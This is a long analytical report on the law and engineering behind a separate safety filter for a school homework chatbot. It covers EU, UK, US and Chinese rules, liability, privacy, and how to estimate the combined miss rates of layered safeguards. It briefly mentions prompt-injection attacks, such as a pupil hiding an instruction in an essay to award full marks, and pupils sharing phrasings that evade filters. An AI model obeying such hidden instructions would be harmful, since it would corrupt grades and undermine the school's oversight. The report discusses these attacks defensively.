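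When a customer becomes the provider, the original provider normally has to help. Under the amended Article 25(2), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, this includes giving the customer technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A customer that ignores this restriction could have to meet all of a provider's duties without the documents it needs to do so.

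Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that release free, open-source tools to the public are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

The Act does not give a model contract for a filter. A useful contract would state the filter's miss rate and false-alarm rate, along with the test data behind them, and require notice before an update. It would also give the provider access to the filter's logs and a way to run its own tests, and set a deadline for reporting failures. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle what a provider can reasonably expect.

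### Who is responsible for the messages the layer reads

The Omnibus leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force alongside the AI Act, so even a low-risk filter must still comply with privacy law. Under the GDPR, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. The school group is the controller because it decides to screen its pupils' messages and chooses the categories. The filter company is its processor as long as it follows the group's instructions.

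Parents and regulators will therefore take complaints to the school first. The school must have a lawful ground for the screening, tell pupils and parents about it in language they understand, and keep no more data than it needs. Consent is a weak ground, because a pupil who needs the chatbot for homework can't freely refuse. A public school would more likely rely on its public task of educating and protecting children, if national law gives it that task.

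Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract between the school and the filter company. The company may process messages only on the school's documented instructions. It needs the school's authorisation before passing them to another company, such as the host of a separate safety model. It must also allow audits, and delete or return the data when the contract ends. If the company uses pupils' messages to train a classifier that it sells to others, it is pursuing its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use. It would then need its own legal ground, and the school would need one for handing over the messages. The simplest solution is to forbid such training in the contract.

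The GDPR calls for extra protection of children's data because children may be less aware of the risks. A message about self-harm or an eating disorder is also health data, which the school may process only on additional grounds. Where an online service relies on a child's own consent, the child must be at least 16, though countries may lower this age to 13. Systematic monitoring of thousands of children with new technology will almost certainly require a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them) before the filter goes live.

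In the school's example, the filter's settings affect privacy. If staff review everything the filter stops, they will read about 1,045 messages a day, of which about 1,000 (96%) will be innocent. These could easily include a pupil's question about a parent's illness. The school could instead have the filter block most categories automatically, without showing the text to anyone, and reserve human review for threats and self-harm.

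EU law on the confidentiality of communications mainly protects messages between people on public networks, so it is a poor fit for a pupil's messages to a chatbot. It is more likely to apply if the filter also reads emails between pupils. If a parent installs a filter at home, the GDPR's household exemption may cover the parent but does not cover the filter company.

Different rules would apply to a school in the United States. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets schools share education records with a contractor that does work the school's staff would otherwise do, if the school keeps direct control over how the contractor uses those records. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent before an online service collects personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission has accepted a school's consent in place of the parents'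 when the service uses the data only for education.

### Who pays in the EU when the layer fails

Suppose the filter misses a pupil's message asking how to hurt a classmate, the chatbot answers, and the classmate ends up in hospital. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, could apply. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Injured people must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that a manufacturer was careless.

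The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a school's computer or in the cloud. The 1985 directive left this in doubt because it did not mention software. The new directive does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A filter built to stop violent requests fits this description well.

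That does not make the company liable for every missed message. No filter catches everything, so a court might decide that people cannot expect a miss rate of zero. The company may point to its published miss rate of 10%, but that would help less if comparable products miss 2%, or if an untested update has raised the company's own rate to 20%. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that their updates introduce after the sale.

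The directive also covers component makers. If the chatbot's developer builds the filter into its product and the filter makes the whole product defective, the injured classmate can claim against both companies. The filter company has a defence if the fault lay in the chatbot's design or in the developer's instructions. If the school connects the filter itself, the developer has a good argument that the filter was outside its control, but the filter company would still be liable for its own defective product.

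The school is not normally a manufacturer, but it could become one by putting its own name on the chatbot. Otherwise, its liability depends on national law on negligence and the supervision of children. For example, it may have to explain why it ignored warnings that the filter was missing threats.

Causation will probably be the hardest part of the classmate's case, because another pupil carried out the attack and might have done so without the chatbot. The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability just because a third party's act contributed to the damage, but the defect must still have been a cause. A court can order the company to disclose evidence such as its logs. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The companies might also argue that the directive does not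 treat mere information as a product, and nobody yet knows how courts will apply that to a chatbot's answer.

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, including physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The 1,000 pupils a day whose harmless messages the filter blocks have no claim under it, and neither does a pupil whose privacy the filter invades. The school can't claim for its own losses, so it needs a warranty and compensation terms in its contract with the filter company. The company can't use that contract to avoid liability to an injured child.

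### Blocking tools in the United States

American law gives filter companies a protection that the EU directive lacks. Section 230(c)(2)(B) of the Communications Act shields providers of interactive computer services from liability for giving others the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. The statute's definitions mention software that filters or screens content. If a publisher sued because a school's filter had blocked its website, the filter company could ask the court to dismiss the claim under this provision.

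The federal appeals court for the western states set a limit in *Enigma Software Group v. Malwarebytes* in 2019. Malwarebytes, a security company, had labelled programs made by its competitor Enigma as potentially unwanted, and its software blocked them. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes did this to harm a rival. The court held that "otherwise objectionable" material does not include software that a company blocks for anticompetitive reasons. It did not find that Malwarebytes had such a motive, but it allowed the case to continue.

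The limit could matter to a filter company that sells its own homework chatbot. If the company blocks pupils from a rival chatbot and calls the rival unsafe, it may have to defend that decision in court. The company would be wise to apply a written policy to its own products as well, and to keep the test results.

Section 230(c)(2)(B) protects companies that help restrict access to material, so it is much less useful when the filter lets something through. The injured classmate would complain that the filter failed to restrict access, and that claim would depend mostly on state law about negligence and defective products. The company might invoke another part of Section 230, which prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of somebody else's content, but courts have not settled whether that rule covers a chatbot's own answers. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, and courts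 have had little chance to apply it to a filter that screens a language model's replies.

### Who must report a serious incident

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that oversees products on sale. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

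A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The supplier of a filter inside a high-risk system does not have the provider's reporting duty unless it is also a provider of a high-risk system. Its written agreement should therefore require it to tell the provider quickly about any failure.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The homework chatbot is not high-risk, so if it helps a pupil hurt a classmate, neither its developer nor the filter company has to report the attack under Article 73. The school would follow its country's child-protection rules and decide whether to call the police. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties.

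If somebody steals the filter company's logs, the company must tell the school without undue delay. The school, as controller, then has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, as it would be with messages about self-harm, the school must also inform the pupils or their parents.

### The answers for the school

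The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* lists the high-risk uses in education: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing which level of education suits someone, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. A system that alerts staff to bullying in corridors or the cafeteria is not among them, because it does not assess academic performance or monitor tests. The school's filter closely resembles that example. Tutoring software that gives feedback without affecting grades is not high-risk either, so the filter is not part of a high-risk system.

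Grading changes which laws apply if the grades, including intermediate ones, count towards a pupil's final result. The same is true if a teacher uses an assistant's end-of-unit reports when deciding on marks.

| Question | Chatbot helps with homework | Chatbot also grades pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Is the filter an AI system? | Yes, if it uses a classifier or a language model | The same |
| Is it high-risk as a safety component? | No | No |
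| Is it part of a high-risk system? | No | Yes, if it affects the grading |
| Who is the provider of the chatbot? | Its developer | Its developer, or the school if the school changed the purpose |
| Does Article 25 require a written agreement with the filter company? | No | Yes, if the grading system uses the filter |
| When do the high-risk duties start? | They do not apply | 2 December 2027 |
| Who is the controller of pupils' data? | The school | The school |
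| Who reports a serious incident under the AI Act? | Nobody | The provider; the school must inform it |

The filter's role in grading depends on how messages move through the system. If every essay passes through the filter, a false alarm can keep a pupil's work from the grader. For example, a pupil could lose a mark because the filter blocked an essay that describes a lynching. Checking essays for prompt injection also affects the result, since a pupil might hide an instruction to award full marks. In both cases the filter helps determine the grade, and under the Commission's draft the filter and the grader would count as one system.

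The school could send graded essays by a separate route and use the filter only for conversation. There would then be a good argument that the filter is separable, but the grader would need its own defence against hidden instructions. That defence would be part of the high-risk system, though it could be much narrower than the filter.

The school's position also depends on what the developer promised. If the developer sells the chatbot for grading, the developer is the provider and the school remains a deployer. If the developer clearly forbade grading and the school uses the chatbot for it anyway, the school becomes the provider of a high-risk system and cannot demand the developer's documents. A school group in that position has little chance of meeting a provider's duties.

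Even as a deployer, a public school would have to assess the grading system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Omnibus lets the school refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the material. The GDPR also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, so a teacher should have the authority and time to change a grade.

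The school would be safer buying a separate grading tool from a developer that accepts the provider's role and keeping the homework chatbot out of grading. Teachers need to know this rule, because a teacher who uses the chatbot's progress reports to decide end-of-term marks could turn it into a high-risk system without changing the software.

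## Meeting rules that already require or approve protective tools

The EU AI Act doesn't require the school group to put a filter in front of its homework chatbot, but some other rules require a tool between people and a digital service. They cover school internet connections, card payments, social media, porn sites and, in China, chatbots. Most of these rules include little detail on how well the tool must work.

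### The American school filter

The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which the US Congress passed in 2000, sets requirements for schools that get federal discounts on internet access through the E-rate programme. Each school must certify that it has an internet safety policy, monitors what pupils do online, and runs a "technology protection measure" (47 U.S.C. § 254(h)(5)). This measure is a filter that blocks pictures that are obscene, show child abuse or are "harmful to minors".

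The school chooses the product. Congress set no accuracy level, and the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees E-rate, has not added one. The school certifies its own compliance, auditors check some schools later, and a school that knowingly violates its certification must repay the discounts. Because the blocking duty covers only visual depictions, an American school could comply by using an ordinary web filter and leave its chatbot's text unchecked.

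*Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, 2002) tested seven such filters on the results of searches that a teenager might make. On the least restrictive settings, the filters blocked on average 87% of the pornographic pages and 1.4% of the health pages. On the most restrictive settings, they blocked 91% of the pornographic pages and 24% of the health pages, about 17 times as many health pages as before. CIPA permits either choice. These products are obsolete, so the figures don't carry over to chatbot filters, but a buyer should expect a similar trade-off.

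It is harder to show that filters change what children see. Przybylski and Nash (2018) studied filters at home, not at school, in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*. They estimated that between 17 and 77 households would have to use a filter to keep one adolescent from seeing sexual material online.

The Supreme Court upheld the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) for public libraries in *United States v. American Library Association* in 2003. The lead opinion addressed concerns about wrongful blocking by noting that adults could easily have the filter switched off. The school provisions let staff disable the filter for an adult with a lawful purpose but give pupils no right to have it disabled, so the school decides whether to unblock, for example, a page about contraception for a fourteen-year-old.

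### The payment-card rule

The card companies impose a similar requirement on businesses by contract. Their Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to any business that stores, processes or transmits card data. Under Requirement 6.4.2 of version 4.0.1 (2024), these businesses must put an automated tool in front of every public web application to continually detect and prevent attacks. The tool must be running and up to date, keep logs, and either block attacks or raise an alert that someone investigates immediately. Businesses usually comply by buying a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the site.

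Until 31 March 2025, a business could go without a protective layer if it had its web applications reviewed at least once a year and after significant changes. The card companies then made the layer compulsory and kept their separate requirement for regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break in.

Large merchants usually hire an assessor qualified by the card industry's standards council, while many smaller ones complete a self-assessment questionnaire. The assessor can confirm that the firewall is in place, but the standard doesn't specify what share of attacks the firewall must stop. It also provides no remedy for customers whose harmless requests the firewall blocks.

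A traditional web firewall looks for things like database commands typed into a form. A prompt injection in plain English can look like any other sentence, so a shop could meet requirement 6.4.2 and still leave the chatbot on its payment page exposed.

### China's refusal test

China has the most specific requirements for chatbots. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on the basic security of generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is recommended, not mandatory, but providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, so they have a strong reason to follow it.

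It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024. Under that document, the provider has to screen what users type, with keyword lists, classifiers or similar methods. It must suspend or otherwise restrict a user who enters illegal material three times in a row or five times in a day. It also runs two refusal tests, each with at least 300 questions drawn from a larger bank:

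- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of the questions that it ought to answer, including ones about Chinese history, culture and politics.

A provider that registers now should use the pass marks in the 2025 text, but the 2024 test is still instructive because the committee set both limits, which stopped providers from passing simply by refusing everything. If the school's hypothetical filter were the only safeguard, it would fail because of its 10% miss rate, even though its 1% false-alarm rate is within the limit. In practice, the test covers the whole service, including the model's own refusals.

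The provider writes the question bank, so it can choose easy questions. It can run the assessment or hire someone else to do it, and the Cyberspace Administration then reviews the result. Users can complain to the provider. The Administration had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many harmful answers got through. The forbidden material also includes political speech, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. A 95% refusal rate would show that a service enforces the policy well, but not whether the policy is good.

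### Ofcom's accredited technology

Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, require social media and search services to use a particular "accredited" technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. The power covers public communications for both kinds of content, but private messages only for CSEA. In the Act, "accredited" describes the product, whereas standards bodies normally reserve the word for organisations that check products.

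The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary of State, on Ofcom's advice, publishes minimum standards of accuracy.
2. Ofcom, or a body that it appoints, accredits products against them.
3. Before ordering a company to use a product, Ofcom obtains a report from an outside expert and sends the company a warning, to which it can respond.
4. Ofcom considers the effects on free expression, privacy and journalism, and whether something less intrusive would work.
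5. The order, called a Technology Notice, names the product and can last up to 36 months. The company can appeal.

A notice can also require the company to run a complaints procedure for users whose posts it takes down. Before the notice expires, Ofcom has to review how effectively the company used the tool.

The procedure has barely started. Ofcom had issued no notices by February 2026 because the government had not yet published the standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*. The government published them on 4 September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). Ofcom also needs an accreditation scheme, which it had not set up as of May. It has very probably not accredited any tools yet. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's log of developments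 under the Act, lists no accredited tool or notice in September or October 2026, though this is weak evidence by itself because the log also omits the new standards.

Under the draft accuracy requirements in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), published in May, assessors grade the developer's evidence on each question rather than applying a maximum error rate. They give five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one for evidence with notable limitations, and zero for missing or misleading evidence. The questions fall under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. A product needs at least 60 out of 100 on each principle and overall, at least 80 on the objective for performance metrics, and at least 40 on every other objective.

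Ofcom gives five sample questions for performance metrics, worth up to 25 points in total. A developer with full marks on four and nothing on the fifth gets 20 points, or 80 out of 100, and passes that objective. One with full marks on three and partial marks on two gets 17 points, or 68, and fails. A developer could therefore pass the objective without a long-term study of its product. The only metric developers must report is the false positive (false-alarm) rate, and Ofcom includes the miss rate among other metrics that may be relevant.

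Ofcom consulted on independent performance testing, in which an assessor would run competing products on the same data, in *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024). MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected making such tests mandatory. Ofcom also decided not to make developers use a common dataset, partly because it could not easily check whether they had run the tests honestly. The same problem affects the results that developers will now choose and submit, but Ofcom reduces it by ensuring that only independently verified results can earn full marks on the main performance question.

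There is a reasonable case for avoiding a single number. Terrorism content often needs more context than a known abuse image does, and a rate measured on one platform may not hold on another. Ofcom plans to consider whether a tool suits a particular platform when it decides on a notice. The drawback is uncertainty for everyone else. Smith (2025) makes this complaint in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* about a separate set of Ofcom proposals, which also describe how to evaluate detection tools without fixing concrete parameters. He argues that human rights law requires clarity when the state makes companies block speech.

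Ofcom has got companies to adopt protective tools without accrediting any of them. Its codes of practice now recommend using hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, to detect intimate images shared without consent. Reed Smith reports that Ofcom approached 25 high-risk services about this. Several are adopting a shared matching system, and several others have blocked UK users. These results don't show how many images the tools catch.

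Even a working accreditation scheme would do little for the school, because the scheme covers only terrorism and CSEA content. An accredited product could still be poor at recognising threats against a classmate.

### Age checks

The Online Safety Act also requires services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from it. The service chooses the method, but the check should meet four Ofcom criteria, according to PC Gamer's *UK Online Safety Act requires 'highly effective' age assurance*. It should be technically accurate (it gets ages right in tests), robust (it keeps doing so under real conditions), reliable (it gives consistent results from trustworthy evidence) and fair (it doesn't work much worse for some groups). Ofcom accepts methods such as matching a face to photo ID, open banking and estimating age from a face, but not a box that users tick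 to say they are 18.

Here too, the regulator has set no minimum accuracy. Biometric Update's *UK tech secretary asks Ofcom to clarify what ‘highly effective age assurance’* describes an industry proposal that checks should keep out more than 95% of under-18s and more than 99% of under-16s. The government asked Ofcom to assess which methods could show that someone is over 16, in preparation for a social media ban. Reed Smith's summary of Ofcom's answer, dated 29 October 2026, lists four types of method but gives no accuracy figure.

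Vendors can have their products independently assessed against ISO/IEC 27566-1, an international standard that gives a framework for age-assurance systems. The Age Check Certification Scheme has published detailed rules for these assessments. Biometric Update's *ACCS publishes conformity assessment requirements for age assurance standard* reports that UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, has cleared the rules, so any suitably accredited certifier can use them. A certificate would help a website choose a vendor, but Ofcom would still hold the website responsible for the whole process.

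Pornhub's case shows what that responsibility involves. In May 2026 the site began relying on age signals from Apple, and in September Ofcom opened an investigation into its owner, Aylo. According to Reed Smith, Aylo may not have done enough to check the method before adopting it. Ofcom isn't investigating how Apple runs its checks. It has also published questions that websites should ask their vendors, including about test results, ways around the check, certificates and appeals. The school could adapt these questions for its filter company.

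The age-check rules come with fines, unlike the English school standards. Ofcom (2026) fined one porn site £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. The site then introduced a check, and later blocked UK visitors.

Reed Smith reports that Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content in the nine months after the Act's child-safety duties began. That finding covers many kinds of content and several safety measures, so it doesn't show that age checks fail. Some sites had not installed the checks properly, and children may have moved to other sites. But a regulator that counted only installed tools would not have known that children's exposure had stayed about the same.

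### England's standards for AI in schools

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out safety standards for products like the school's chatbot, which the department last updated on 19 January 2026. The standards are guidance, mainly for suppliers, and SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, described the 2025 version as non-statutory. Schools still have a statutory reason to consider them, because government safeguarding guidance tells schools to have appropriate filtering and monitoring. Smoothwall's *The 2026 DfE Filtering and Monitoring Standards* quotes a new paragraph that tells schools introducing generative AI to assess the risks with reference to the product standards.

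A product for pupils must "effectively and reliably" keep them from harmful or inappropriate content. Filtering must continue throughout a conversation, adapt to age and special educational needs, and work on images, misspellings and several languages. The product must also record prompts and responses, alert staff to attempts to reach harmful content, and immediately explain to the pupil why it blocked something.

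Suppose the school group is in England. Its filter can meet only some of these demands.

| What the department expects | What the filter can do | What else the school needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering that lasts through a conversation | Check each message, and earlier ones if the chatbot sends them | A chatbot that passes on the conversation history |
| An immediate explanation of a block | Return a reason | Wording that suits each age group |
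| Alerts to the safeguarding lead | Send them | A named contact and an agreed deadline |
| Detection of distress, including patterns such as late-night use | Recognise worrying messages | Usage records for each pupil |
| Hints before full answers, and time limits | Very little | A chatbot designed to do this |
| Tests of new versions before release | Nothing by itself | Tests by both suppliers, and a test of the two products together |

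The department's section on testing allows for "a separate safety layer", so buying a filter from another company is acceptable. But the department also says that filtering should be embedded in the product a school buys and work as a complete solution. It places responsibility on the suppliers that deal directly with schools. The group has two such suppliers, and each could blame the other when a message gets through. The group would be better off if the chatbot supplier took responsibility for the combined system in writing.

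The requirement for alerts is the most awkward to meet. Since about 96% of the filter's blocks are false alarms, staff who got an alert for each one would soon stop reading them. The department also asks for reports that don't burden staff too much. The group could send immediate alerts for threats and self-harm and put the rest in a weekly summary. If a tenth of the 1,045 daily blocks fell into those two categories, staff would still get about 105 alerts a day. A strict reader might object that the standards call for alerts about all harmful content, so the group should record why it chose this arrangement.

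In the standards, the department also expects pupils to get an explanation when the filter blocks them. Most blocks are false alarms, so far more pupils would use the explanation to rephrase an honest question than to get round the filter.

The standards name no one to check compliance, so suppliers assess themselves. Teachmate (2026), which sells AI tools for teachers, published a table of how it complies and noted that the filtering standards don't apply to it because pupils don't use its product. Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards* makes that claim for Oak National Academy. Both may be right, but schools have to rely on the suppliers' own statements. The meaning of some standards is also still unsettled. AIEOU's *Call for Submissions* invites examples for an online guide that Oxford University is developing with the department.

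### Accuracy, checkers and appeals

Compared side by side, the rules are much firmer about having a tool than about its errors.

| Rule | Who chooses the tool | Required accuracy | Who checks | How to contest a wrong block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPA | The school | None | The school itself, with some later audits | Staff may disable the filter for adults |
| PCI DSS 6.4.2 | The business | None | A qualified assessor or the business itself | No route |
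| China's chatbot standard | The AI provider | Limits on both kinds of error, in the 2024 document | The provider or a hired assessor, then the state | Complain to the provider |
| Ofcom's accredited technology | Ofcom, in a notice | Scores for evidence, in the May draft | Ofcom or its appointee | A complaints procedure, if the notice requires one |
| UK age checks | The website | None | Ofcom, through investigations; certifiers, if the vendor wants | Ofcom tells services to consider appeals |
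| English school AI standards | The supplier or school | None | Nobody named | A complaints process for safety issues |

No rule currently sets how accurate a chatbot filter in an English school must be, and no official body checks it. The Department for Education expects suppliers to have a formal complaints process, but describes it as a way to resolve safety problems with the software. The process may therefore not cover appeals over blocked requests, such as a pupil's request for help with an essay on lynching.

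The lack of an independent checker is probably the most serious gap. If the department set a maximum miss rate of 5%, suppliers could claim to meet it on test messages they chose themselves, and schools could not easily tell which claims were true. Even without an official limit, schools could use an independent checker's results to compare products and set their own limits.

The school group can fill part of each gap through its contract. It can limit both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, since the filter company could meet a limit on only one by letting the other rise. It can choose the tester itself and require a new test after each major update. For appeals, the chatbot could show a button under each blocked message that lets the pupil send it to a teacher. If 5% of the 1,000 pupils whose harmless messages are blocked each day pressed it, teachers across the group would have about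 50 appeals a day to read. They could unblock the harmless questions and report the mistakes to the filter company.

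## Estimating how much protection a separate layer adds

If the school group leaves the developer's own safeguards on behind its filter, a harmful request has to get past both. Multiplying their miss rates gives the combined miss rate only under certain conditions, which two AI filters often fail to meet. Engineers who protect chemical plants and aircraft use this calculation only when those conditions hold. Two layers that each miss one message in ten would then together miss one in a hundred.

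### When a plant safeguard counts

Chemical plants and refineries follow IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) arranges a plant's protection in layers. The innermost layer is the ordinary control system. It is surrounded by alarms and automatic shut-offs that prevent an accident, then equipment that limits the damage, and finally emergency plans for the plant and its neighbours.

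Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how far these layers reduce the risk of a particular accident. An annex to IEC (2016) offers guidance on the method but sets no requirements. The analyst estimates how often the cause occurs and multiplies that by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a stuck level gauge makes the control system overfill a tank once every ten years, an automatic shut-off fails 1 time in 20, and a wall around the tank leaks 1 time in 100. The liquid would then escape about once in 20,000 years (10 × 20 × 100).

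Only some safeguards can be counted in that multiplication. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from the process-safety consultancy Primatech, requires a safeguard to be effective against the accident in question, independent, and auditable, meaning that the company can check periodically that it still works. Analysts may also require it to be dependable, with a known chance of failure, and specific, meaning designed to prevent or limit this hazard.

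Primatech's key test is independence, meaning that a safeguard must not depend on whatever caused the accident or on another safeguard the analyst has already counted. If the shut-off relies on the same stuck gauge as the control system, the analyst does not count it, and the estimated frequency rises from one escape in 20,000 years to one in 1,000. Where one cause could disable two safeguards, Primatech advises counting only one.

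The same tests work for the school's filter.

| Test | Question for the school |
|---|---|
| Specific | Has the school switched on a category for this harm? |
| Independent of the cause | Could a message that tricks the chatbot, such as a prompt injection, also trick the filter? |
| Independent of other safeguards | Does the filter share a model, training data or a policy with the developer's safeguards? |
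| Dependable | Does anyone know its miss rate on messages like these pupils'? |
| Auditable | Can the school test the filter and read its logs? |

The answers can differ from one harm to the next, so the same filter may earn credit against violent requests and none against cheating.

IEC requires analysts to assume that the ordinary control system, when counted as a safeguard, reduces risk by a factor of less than ten unless it meets the standard's stricter design rules. IEC notes that part of the control system may also cause the accident. A chatbot's safety training is similar, because the model that fails to refuse a request also writes the harmful answer.

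### Why a plant's failure rates don't transfer to a filter

IEC grades automatic safety functions by "safety integrity level" (SIL). At level 1, the lowest, a function's average probability of failing when the plant needs it (its "probability of failure on demand") is at least 1% and below 10%. Each higher level is ten times stricter. A filter that misses exactly 10% of what it should catch falls just short of level 1. In *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity*, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls a function that reduces risk by a factor of ten or less "sub-SIL".

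A vendor whose filter misses 5% could therefore claim a "level 1" failure rate, but the claim would mislead buyers because these figures are for safeguards that a plant rarely needs. HSE's *Control systems* defines low demand as no more than once a year. If a tank overfills once every ten years and its shut-off fails one time in ten, the shut-off lets an overfill through once a century. The school's filter has to stop 50 harmful messages a day, so the same failure rate lets five through every day.

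For functions in constant use, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, gives the limit for level 1 as one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The school's filter misses a harmful message roughly every five hours, about 20,000 times as often as that limit allows. But many missed messages hurt nobody, because the chatbot may refuse anyway or the pupil may be joking. A fair comparison would use the rate at which missed messages lead to injury, which the school almost certainly doesn't know.

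Plant engineers haven't fully settled this question either. NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, points out in a 2025 note that IEC 61511 permits both measures for functions a plant needs often but gives no guidance on choosing between them.

Filters and valves also fail for different reasons. A valve may rust and stick, and a periodic test will find the fault. A filter usually misses a message because of its wording, and it will probably miss the same wording again unless someone changes the filter. The IEC calls this a "systematic" failure, meaning one that has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design or the way people work. It adds that engineers usually can't quantify how well a system avoids such failures.

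The filter's 10% is therefore an average for a particular mix of messages, and some harmful messages are more likely to get through than others. Unlike tank overfills, these failures can also spread from one user to another. If a pupil finds a phrasing that works and posts it in a group chat, the filter may miss every copy, and the average will rise even though the software hasn't changed.

IEC requires companies to check in operation whether safeguards fail and face demands as rarely as the designers assumed. The school can do this much sooner than a plant can, because it gets 50 events a day, while a plant may wait years for enough to judge by.

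### When both safeguards miss

The chance that two safeguards both miss a harmful message is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

The vertical bar means "given that". The last term is the share of the first safeguard's misses that the second one also misses. Suppose the school gets 50 harmful messages a day and the developer's safeguards miss 10% of them, or five. How much protection the filter adds depends on how many of those five it catches.

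| Share of those five that the filter also misses | Harmful messages that pass both each day |
|---|---|
| 10%, as independence implies | 0.5 |
| 40% | 2 |
| 100% | 5 |

The vendor's claim of a 10% miss rate can be true in every row. In the middle row, the filter misses two of the five messages that the developer's safeguards missed and three of the other 45, or five of 50 overall. A buyer who knows only the overall rate cannot tell whether the filter reduces the daily number of messages that get past both layers to 0.5 or leaves it at five.

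Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same relationship with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the two safeguards fail independently:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. When both are 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of only one third raises it from 1% to 4%, as the middle row of the table shows. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the filter still has value despite the correlation. It stops three of the five messages that the developer's safeguards let through, compared with 4.5 if the misses were independent.

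Both formulas assume that the two safeguards check the same text. If the gateway masks a name or rewrites part of a message before sending it on, the developer's safeguards receive different text, and the only way to learn the joint rate is to test the assembled system. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with seven safeguards. In every comparison precise enough to tell, combining the separately measured miss rates made the assembled system look safer than it was.

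A second safeguard can catch more harmful messages, which must get past both, but it can also add false alarms, because either safeguard can block a harmless message on its own. If the developer's safeguards also block 1% of harmless messages, independently of the filter, pupils will run into about 1,990 wrongful blocks a day instead of 1,000. In the worst case, a second filter misses every harmful message that the developer's safeguards miss and only blocks more homework.

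### Why safeguards miss the same messages

Two companies' safeguards can use different technology and still miss the same messages if their policies have the same gap. Suppose the developer and the filter company both screen for violence, hate and sexual content, and two of the 50 harmful messages each day are about blackmailing a classmate for money. Neither safeguard has a category for blackmail, so both miss those two. Suppose each also misses three of the other 48, independently. On average, both will miss about 0.2 of those 48, so about 2.2 harmful messages a day get past both safeguards, almost all because of the missing category. The school could fix this by adding a category for blackmail, but a more capable model with the same three categories would still miss those messages.

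Shared training data can have a similar effect. If both companies trained their classifiers on the same public collection of harmful prompts, mostly written by adults, neither classifier has learned how twelve-year-olds threaten each other.

The two safeguards may also rest on the same base model, the general model that a company adapts for its own product. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. On that second leaderboard, a shared base architecture added about eight percentage points to the agreement, and a shared developer added about seven.

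Buyers can't always discover such a connection. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. The school can ask the filter company in writing which base model its filter uses.

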